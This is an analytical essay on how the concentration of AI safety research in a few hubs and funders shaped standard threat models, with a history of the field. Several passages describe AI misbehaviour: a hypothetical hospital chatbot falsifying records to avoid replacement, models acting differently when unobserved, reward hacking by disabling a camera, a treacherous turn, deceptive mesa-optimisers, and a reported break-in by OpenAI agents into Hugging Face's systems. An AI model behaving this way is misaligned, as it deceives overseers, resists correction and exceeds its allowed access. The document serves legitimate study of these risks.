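# How the geographic concentration of AI safety research shaped its threat models

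## What a threat model is and which ones became standard

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. It is young as a named field with its own employers, funders and training courses, and it developed in a few places, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London. A handful of large funders paid for much of the early work, and researchers debated it on a few online forums. Many of these people had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The list of dangers they worried about is fairly short, and something close to it now appears in AI companies' safety policies and in official European guidance. Would people working in Beijing, Nairobi or São Paulo have listed the same dangers? If not, did the field miss anything important? The answers depend on what a threat model is and on who counts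 as working on AI safety.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong with an AI system. A full one covers where the harm starts, how it unfolds, who is hurt, how many people are hurt, and who could prevent it. The term comes from computer security, where it describes an attacker. Researchers who test whether a model can withstand attack still use it that way. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that these researchers write down the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge before they start testing.

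AI researchers have since extended the term to harms with no attacker, which some dislike. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathways" because "threat" implies that somebody is doing the threatening. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice for AI companies, uses "risk modelling" for much the same reason. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines threat modelling as working out how "different threat actors" could use frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to bring about catastrophic outcomes. That definition excludes a clinic that buys a bad chatbot in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a looser definition, "the specific ways that models might pose threats",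 which could include the clinic.

Threat models matter because developers base their tests on them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. They then work out the minimum abilities a model would need for each path and build tests for those abilities, so a harm with no identified path gets no test. If a model comes close to that minimum, the company prepares safeguards. When the threat model changes, the threshold changes too. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised one of its weapons thresholds "to better track the threat model of concern".

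A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first description. Suppose a public hospital installs a chatbot to answer patients' questions and suggest how urgently each patient needs a doctor.

One researcher describes the hospital's AI model as a possible misaligned agent, a system whose training has left it with goals its makers did not intend. In this scenario, the harm originates in the model. It behaves well in testing, the staff come to rely on it, and the hospital connects it to patient records and ordering systems. One day it falsifies a record to hide something that would have led to its replacement. Patients are harmed first, but the researcher worries more about copies of the same model that may be running in other hospitals and in ministries. The company that trained the model is the main party able to act. This scenario is slightly ahead of the companies' own thinking.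 Anthropic has a category for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, but it expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, and possibly later in government and "other high-stakes settings".

Another researcher, who isn't concerned with the chatbot's goals, sees the same chatbot as an unaudited product. The makers tested it on people who type full sentences in English and know the names of their illnesses, but the patients here mix two languages and share a phone with a cousin. The chatbot misreads a local phrase for chest pain and tells a woman to come back on Monday. Nobody checks its advice against what happened to the patients, so the error repeats, affecting a few people at a time, mostly those who already had the worst care. The hospital's purchasing office could prevent this, as could the health ministry or the nurses, if somebody gave them the authority.

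In Chin's terms, an AI system can succeed at something people do not want or fail at something they do want, and each of the two researchers studies one of these problems. Their experiments barely overlap. The researcher worried about misalignment builds a mock hospital, gives the model a chance to alter a record unseen, and compares its conduct when its inputs suggest that someone is watching with its conduct when they suggest that nobody is. She may also study the model's internal activity for signs of concealment. Her colleague collects a few thousand real questions from the waiting room, asks local nurses to grade the model's answers, and breaks the errors down by language, age and sex. He is concerned with whether a test result holds outside the test, which the European drafters call external validity. A chatbot could pass either set of tests and fail the other. The sabotage experiments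 can run anywhere with access to the model and enough computing power, but her colleague's study has to collect its questions from real patients on site.

Framing a threat means choosing how to describe it, and so deciding what counts as the danger, who is at risk and who should act. This usually happens before anyone has gathered data.

### The standard list

A threat model is standard when research agendas, company safety policies and training courses assume it without arguing for it. Four threat models are standard in this sense. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Weapons misuse means that somebody uses AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattack means that somebody uses AI to attack computers. Automated AI research means that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. This isn't a harm in itself,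 but people fear it would make every other danger arrive faster than they can prepare for it. Some of these threat models are much older than the companies that now test for them.

Current lists overlap heavily but not completely. The categories in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) appear below alongside those of the European code, Anthropic and Google.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | European Commission, July 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
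|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Yes for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological still under research | Yes | Yes, for chemical and biological | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No threshold of its own | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | As one source of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Related abilities still under research | Yes | Yes, as sabotage by AI systems | Yes, as misalignment, in one category with automated research |
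| Manipulation of beliefs | Outside the framework | Yes | No threshold of its own | Yes |

Companies still disagree about whether manipulation, in the bottom row, belongs on the list, while for biological weapons they disagree only about where to draw the line. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. Five months later Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own list, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

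That difference is a fair test of whether a threat model is standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The category and its threshold already existed by the time of OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the open question was whether Astra had reached that threshold.

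OpenAI is unusually explicit about which risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The unaudited hospital chatbot fits these criteria poorly. The harm is plausible, and a researcher with enough time could measure it. But hospitals were buying unsuitable equipment long before AI, so the risk is hardly new, and it builds slowly enough that the hospital could switch to something better, though that would not help patients who had already died. Each criterion is reasonable for a company deciding what to prepare for, but together they favour sudden, unprecedented events over the steady accumulation of familiar ones.

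The list does not cover every risk that companies address. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address others. Still, the list has a special status, and law is beginning to entrench it. Under the European code, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's examples include discrimination and environmental damage, but each provider must identify these risks itself. OpenAI (2026) has since explained how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and it kept its existing framework as the foundation.

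### Safety and ethics

Much of what the list leaves out belongs to AI ethics, where a largely different network of scholars studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. When a system fails, ethics researchers tend to look for the cause in the institutions around it and the history reflected in its data, while safety researchers tend to look for it in the system's objective.

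The division also appears in policy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Blueprint treats safety as a matter of audits, careful use of data and protection from discrimination, while SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy one and violate the other. Wang thinks the vagueness of "safety" is useful up to a point, because it lets people who disagree about the danger work together, but that it also hides the question of who is being kept safe. That question can sound idle when the discussion is about risk to all humanity, but it is the main one for somebody whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits.

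Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics, and 609 on both. About 83% of collaborations were within one field, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the co-authorship links between the two fields.

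The figures are striking, though I would not lean on them too hard.

The labels are based on keyword counts. By the same measure, 51% of authors with two or more papers had published on both sides, which suggests that the two camps are not completely separate. People seem to cross over more readily in their topics than in their choice of co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the distance between AI ethics and AI safety researchers to a complaint on each side. Ethics researchers say that talk of improbable catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Safety researchers answer that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to implement. Co-authorship data can't settle either complaint. It shows that the two groups seldom write together, which could be true whether one takes funding from the other or they are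 funded separately.

### A broad field and a narrow one

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary itself is a mistake. They defend the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this view, studies of biased hiring software and of AI-assisted bioterrorism are both safety research. The definition excludes, for example, work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, or on securing justice for those it has already harmed.

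The two philosophers concede that most safety researchers would probably agree with the definition if asked, but argue that the same people talk and act as if something narrower were true. The Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives as its main reason for existing that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in a guide to the field, uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people in every area. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this habit the Catastrophic Conception. Their evidence is well-chosen quotations rather than a survey, so it shows that some prominent people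 and organisations have the habit, but not how common it is.

They have two main arguments against it. The first is continuity. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a field that studies only the instructions will miss part of the explanation. The second is gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, and only the team that presented its results as a lesson about future catastrophes would count as doing safety work.

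Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that a broader field would neglect extinction. They reply that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority, and would still come first if work on them prevented the most harm, which they doubt. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but their comparison partly assumes its conclusion. They imagine a broad community that ranks projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, then find that it prevents more harm than a narrow one. A real broad community could rank projects badly, and a narrow one might gain something from specialising.

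Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a very different picture in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of what researchers publish. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed the references of eleven influential papers, and screened about 2,800 candidates down to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models go wrong because data are messy or unusual. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a model gave the answer it did. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", includes papers on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, along with the few papers directly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

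Differences in method explain much of the disagreement over whether AI safety is mostly about catastrophe or messy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which was bound to bring in a lot of work on unreliable data, although they kept only papers that gave a need for safe AI as a motive. Their search ended on November 1, 2023. It left out online forums, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities, and captured only part of the work that appears first as preprints. Harding and Kirk-Giannini drew much of their evidence from those forums and preprints.

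Both accounts can be right, because "the field" has two meanings. Broadly, it means anyone who works to make AI systems safe, including an engineer in Edinburgh or Chengdu who has never read a forum post about superintelligence. It can also mean the core community that built AI safety as a named field, a fairly small network of researchers, funders and forum users, many of them linked to effective altruism. Geography is unlikely to explain the broad field's interests, since engineers worry about noisy data wherever they work. The claim that people in a few places chose which dangers to focus on, and perhaps gave others too little attention, applies mainly to the narrow field. Its concerns are also much closer to the lists of dangers that companies now test for.

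## How concentrated AI safety research is

AI safety research could be concentrated in several ways. Most papers might come from a few countries, most of the workforce might live in a few cities, a few donors might fund most of the grants, or researchers might write mainly with people in their own circle. The best available data are on papers, but they describe the broad field. Figures for the core community are rougher, and many come from its own members.

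### Papers

The largest count of AI safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. American organisations had authors on 30% of them, European organisations on 18% and Chinese organisations on 12%. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, the shares were 44% for American organisations, 18% for Chinese and 17% for European.

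The United States dominates AI safety research by volume, but an article with an American author was about as likely as one with a Chinese author to become highly cited. Dividing a country's share of top-cited articles by its share of all articles gives 1.47 for the United States, 1.5 for China and 0.94 for Europe. A ratio above 1 means that articles become highly cited more often than their number would predict. The American lead over China among top-cited articles therefore comes entirely from publishing more articles.

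The pattern also appears in other years. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and ETO's newest country table covers 2019 to 2024. Each cell below gives a region's share of all articles, its share of top-cited articles, and the ratio between them.

| Years | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40%, 58%, 1.45 | 12%, 20%, 1.67 | 19%, 15%, 0.79 |
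| 2018–2023 | 30%, 44%, 1.47 | 12%, 18%, 1.50 | 18%, 17%, 0.94 |
| 2019–2024 | 21%, 30%, 1.43 | 12%, 16%, 1.33 | No combined figure |

The percentages in the last row are heavily rounded, and the two leading countries are closer when the shares are calculated from the underlying counts. Of 11,829 American articles, 13.9% were top-cited, compared with 13.5% of 6,772 Chinese articles. The share was 12.7% for Britain and 19.4% for Australia. India's output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but only 4.3% of its articles were top-cited. The United States still leads China in average citations per article, 48 to 36, because its most-cited papers are cited more than China's.

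The first column shows the American share falling from 40% to 21% in two updates, but these tables can't show how fast it really fell, most likely because the data or the classification changed between releases. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, yet the next table has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Moving the six-year window forward by a year should have added articles, since American output rose 66% between 2019 and 2024 by ETO's own figures. Chinese output rose 365%, so the American share is probably falling.

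The shares also depend on which articles are counted. ETO identified them with a machine-learning model trained on what it calls a very broad definition, which covers security and related concerns, and it warns that the model sometimes picks up articles that don't belong. Data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent clusters in ETO's earlier analysis, so the total includes a good deal of AI ethics research.

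ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out anything published only in Chinese. This must understate China's share of output, by an unknown amount. It may also inflate China's ratio, if Chinese researchers tend to publish their strongest work in English. Articles with no information about where their authors work still count toward the total, which lowers every country's share.

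Even with those flaws, the count shows that the literature has no single centre. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh produced the most articles between 2019 and 2024, but its 646 articles were little more than 1% of the total. The ten most productive organisations together produced at most about 8%, and less if any articles had authors at more than one of them. Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most top-cited articles. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies publish much of what they learn about safety on their own websites or keep it private, and ETO leaves out non-public research.

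Narrower definitions of AI safety produce much smaller counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 34 safety papers at major AI conferences in 2020, 0.5% of those accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. ETO's total averages 7,500 papers a year. Conferences publish only part of the literature, but most of the difference must come from the definition. Depending on the definition used, a credible count can support describing AI safety as tiny or as a large international enterprise.

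Research on bias, which critics often present as the neglected alternative, is no more evenly spread. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found that American researchers were first authors of 48.7% of them. The American share was 58.3% in the part of the field that supplies general definitions of fairness. The paper also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.78 for first-authored papers across 52 countries, on a scale where 0 means every country contributes equally and 1 means one country contributes everything. These figures aren't directly comparable with ETO's, which credit every country with an author on the paper. Still, a large American presence evidently does not by itself lead a field to focus on extinction and bioweapons.

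### People

The core AI safety community has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, according to the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025. An earlier version put the total at 400 in 2022. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the community would fit on one transatlantic flight.

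The 2025 headcount lists organisations with an estimate of how many people at each work on safety. Its compiler searched for groups online and based the estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The results are uneven. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical safety staff and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind with 30, which at least one reader found surprisingly low. One research group appears twice. A member of a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people put the real number nearer 18, while someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought perhaps a quarter of them were relevant.

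The omission of Chinese groups matters more for geography. The technical list includes only one group at a Chinese university, and a reader pointed out that many others were missing, including some that describe themselves as AI safety groups. A headcount that starts from organisations its compiler can easily find will include most of the people in Berkeley and London but few of those in Beijing or Shanghai. It measures the core community fairly well, but it can't show that safety researchers in general live in the same places.

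The list's 2025 count of 1,100 people is also out of date. Training fellowships for people entering AI safety expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice that number. Many of them won't stay in the field, and some were already working in it, but 1,100 is now better treated as a minimum.

Counts by city are weaker evidence still. *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a count from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Of 112 vacancies in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco and 16 in London, together more than two-thirds of the total. The other 35 were elsewhere or remote. Vacancies show where organisations were hiring at the time, which may differ from where people already worked. The board also lists employers that its editors consider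 worth working for, so a robotics laboratory in Munich that tests its machines for safety would be unlikely to appear.

People inside the community describe a similar distribution. *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with smaller groups in cities such as Boston, Toronto and Singapore. It gives no numbers, but it describes a mechanism that would maintain this distribution: many jobs require or strongly favour moving to a hub, which is easier for a recent graduate than for a 40-year-old with a mortgage and children at school.

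### Money

Philanthropic money is far more concentrated than papers or people. The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up and provide most of its money. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

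Coefficient Giving's funding commitments for AI have risen steeply. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and starting organisations). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The money may take years to reach the recipients.

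An estimate made within the field in spring 2026 puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic spending on AI safety at well over half, though the exact share is hard to determine because some grants are not public. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, another important funder, directed over $60 million in 2025. That is about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio that year. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An independent non-profit in Berkeley may well depend on Moskovitz's fortune in a way that a researcher at Google does not.

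Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, so a single donor's grant had paid for much of the independent scrutiny available.

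A much larger source of money appeared in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the charitable commitments that came with the sale:

- Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23.
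- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more. Both figures assume a price of about $95 a share.
- The seven founders have promised 80% of their personal holdings, or $112 billion at the initial price of $83. The company's own filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of this money is available yet, because most holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days and the founders may have to wait a year. The sums also change daily. The first two commitments were together worth about $156 billion when trading began and $144 billion two sessions later. OpenAI has a comparable pool in the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company, which Bradley Olson (2026) valued at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

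Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund would be about $740 million, twice what Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio in 2025. But Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving, according to Bradley Olson. Donors close to the core community have other priorities too. Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation have committed to bringing their funding for GiveWell's global health recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

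The new money will certainly come from more donors, but it may not make funding less concentrated. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme, and Pollard puts the staff at 5,300, so about 2,600 people may be making their own choices about where to give. Some will give to malaria charities or animal welfare. They all work for one company headquartered in San Francisco, though, and their donations will rise and fall with its share price.

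The older money is also exposed to that price. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the largest donors are heavily invested in AI. A commenter on his draft suggested that money for safety might matter much less in that case, since a crash could mean that AI progress had slowed.

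### Social ties

Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83% for collaborations within one field comes from a network in which each point is an author and each line joins two people who have written a paper together. They dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. Of the lines involving a safety researcher, 73.5% joined two safety researchers. The equivalent share for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

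Some clustering would appear in any network, so the study compared the real one with two artificial versions. One kept every co-authorship link but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The other kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who they were. The real network was more divided than either, though not completely. In it, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% in the version with shuffled labels.

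Roytburg and Miller also find that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the effect comes from ordinary patterns of scientific collaboration, in which a few senior people write with almost everyone. They also stress that the links are fragile, because the paths through that top 1% disappear when the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same happens in both artificial networks.

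None of this measures geography, because the network contains no information about where researchers live. The network would look just as divided if all the safety and ethics researchers worked in the same building. It also leaves out preprints, where much of the core community's work first appears.

Using different methods, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found an even sharper separation between AI safety and AI ethics. The study collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from earlier reviews of AI safety and the publications of 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 attacked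 the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score for never mentioning that field. Someone who has found a faster way to detect corrupted training data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The result shows that most papers stay within one subject, as papers in most disciplines do, and it is little evidence of hostility.

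The evidence for ties between people who share a city is mostly testimony. *There should be more AI safety hubs* describes shared offices, including Constellation, Mox and LISA, where small organisations and independent researchers work side by side. It argues for spreading out partly on the grounds that too much closeness leads to groupthink. It also reports that the British and Bay Area communities already have distinct identities and priorities, and that arguments between them improve the work on both sides. If so, views differ by location even within the core community.

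### A small core in a growing field

Conference papers allow a rough comparison between the core community and everyone else. From 2019 to mid-2026, the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety, defined fairly narrowly to exclude fairness and general reliability. A search of affiliations and acknowledgements linked about 600 of them to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The linked papers made up five of the nine accepted in 2019 and 150 of the 954 accepted in 2026, or roughly one in six. The search missed credits in appendices, so the core's real share is somewhat higher, but most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to the core.

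The funding acknowledged in those papers is much less varied. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 of them, while the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. People who take up AI safety research today will probably start outside the core community, perhaps at a university that has never hosted a reading group on existential risk. If they need a philanthropic grant, though, there is still a good chance they will apply to Coefficient Giving.

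## Where the standard threat models came from

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines decades before the term "AI safety" was in use. Most of the threat models that companies now test for are more specific and go back to a small group of later writers. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for worrying about AI systems that seek power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He named eight predecessors, from Yudkowsky in 2008 to Ngo in 2020, all of whom worked in England or the United States.

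### From a mailing list to Oxford

The idea that a superintelligent machine might ruin the world by pursuing the wrong goal is older than the Bay Area hub, and it spread first among people who knew one another online. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, to February 2000. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started in Atlanta that July and moved to Silicon Valley only in 2005. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, wanted researchers to build "Friendly AI", a system with benevolent goals from the start. A member of the list recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that Yudkowsky had been pressing for this since about the list's beginning, and that "everyone was still spread out".

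The best-known illustration of the worry comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short chapter Nick Bostrom wrote as a philosopher at Oxford. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its goals need not resemble human ones, and could be as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Since it would be better than people at planning and research, they probably couldn't stop it. A well-meaning team that made a mistake in the goal system could therefore build a machine that turned "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

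Bostrom called the chapter a "cartoonish sketch", and he drew on Yudkowsky for the proposal to give the machine a friendly top goal. He also made two points that people repeat less often. He warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, a danger that none of the four standard threat models describes. And he argued that the world should develop superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

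Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with initial money from the technology writer James Martin through a school he had endowed at the university. FHI did not yet specialise in AI, and its first major project, which was EU-funded, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he describes as neither unbiased nor complete, recounts that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI had circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

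*Superintelligence* contains the full argument behind the paperclip example. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once people can no longer correct it.

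By Sandberg's figures, between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60% of its money from Martin's school, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy's two large grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, came after the book, so they can't explain why Bostrom wrote it, though they helped the institute grow to about 40 staff.

FHI also helped to create the field's main forum. In November 2006 it started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality whose main contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts on the blog became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009, and some of the first users came from the SL4 mailing list. By then SL4, FHI and LessWrong had overlapping members.

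Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website. In the statement, FHI pointed out that leading AI laboratories and government agencies were now pursuing topics that had once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

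### Puerto Rico and the cleaning robot

David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as "very fringe". Sandberg remembers AI practitioners doubting that there was any real science in it.

A private meeting in San Juan in January 2015 helped to change that. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, organised it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* names the Cambridge centre's Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the funder. AI researchers from universities and companies spent a long weekend with specialists in economics, law and ethics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference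 in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission. The people FHI sent included Stuart Armstrong, whose biography appears in *The Future of AI* (2015).

The meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute made its first grants, including $1.8 million to FHI researchers. Another grant supported Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, while he worked on a paper that presented a version of the problem for machine-learning researchers.

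That paper was Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, all institutions based in the Bay Area. They kept their distance from Bostrom, writing that one need not invoke superintelligent agents to discuss accidents and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their example is a robot that cleans an office:

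- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess or disables its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check every decision, yet the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- **Unsafe exploration.** It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
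- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices and now works in a factory, where the same habits are dangerous.

Reward hacking has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip story, though on a very different scale. In both, a designer writes down an objective, and the system satisfies the wording while defeating the purpose. The paper turned that worry into experiments a graduate student could run.

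*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind but built a system that produced "harmful and unexpected results". It treats fairness, privacy and abuse as separate but related problems, and calls work on them urgent. Because it classifies failures by where the design process went wrong, it has no obvious place for harm to a patient whose hospital bought a badly tested chatbot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined this weakness by matching three of the original five problems to real cases and looking for what the categories missed.

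### Deceptive alignment, step by step

The cleaning robot has whatever objective its designers gave it. A harder problem is a system that comes out of training with a different objective and hides the difference. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the first full treatment of this problem. MIRI supported the research, and two of the five authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, appear in a photograph of a safety discussion at FHI in January 2018, so the work had ties to both Berkeley and Oxford.

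Training searches for model parameters that score well on a set objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The resulting model may sometimes carry out a search of its own, comparing possible plans against an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser. Nobody writes its internal objective directly, so it can differ from the base objective. For example, engineers might train a system to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" would earn identical scores in those mazes, but could lead to different behaviour in a maze with a blue door.

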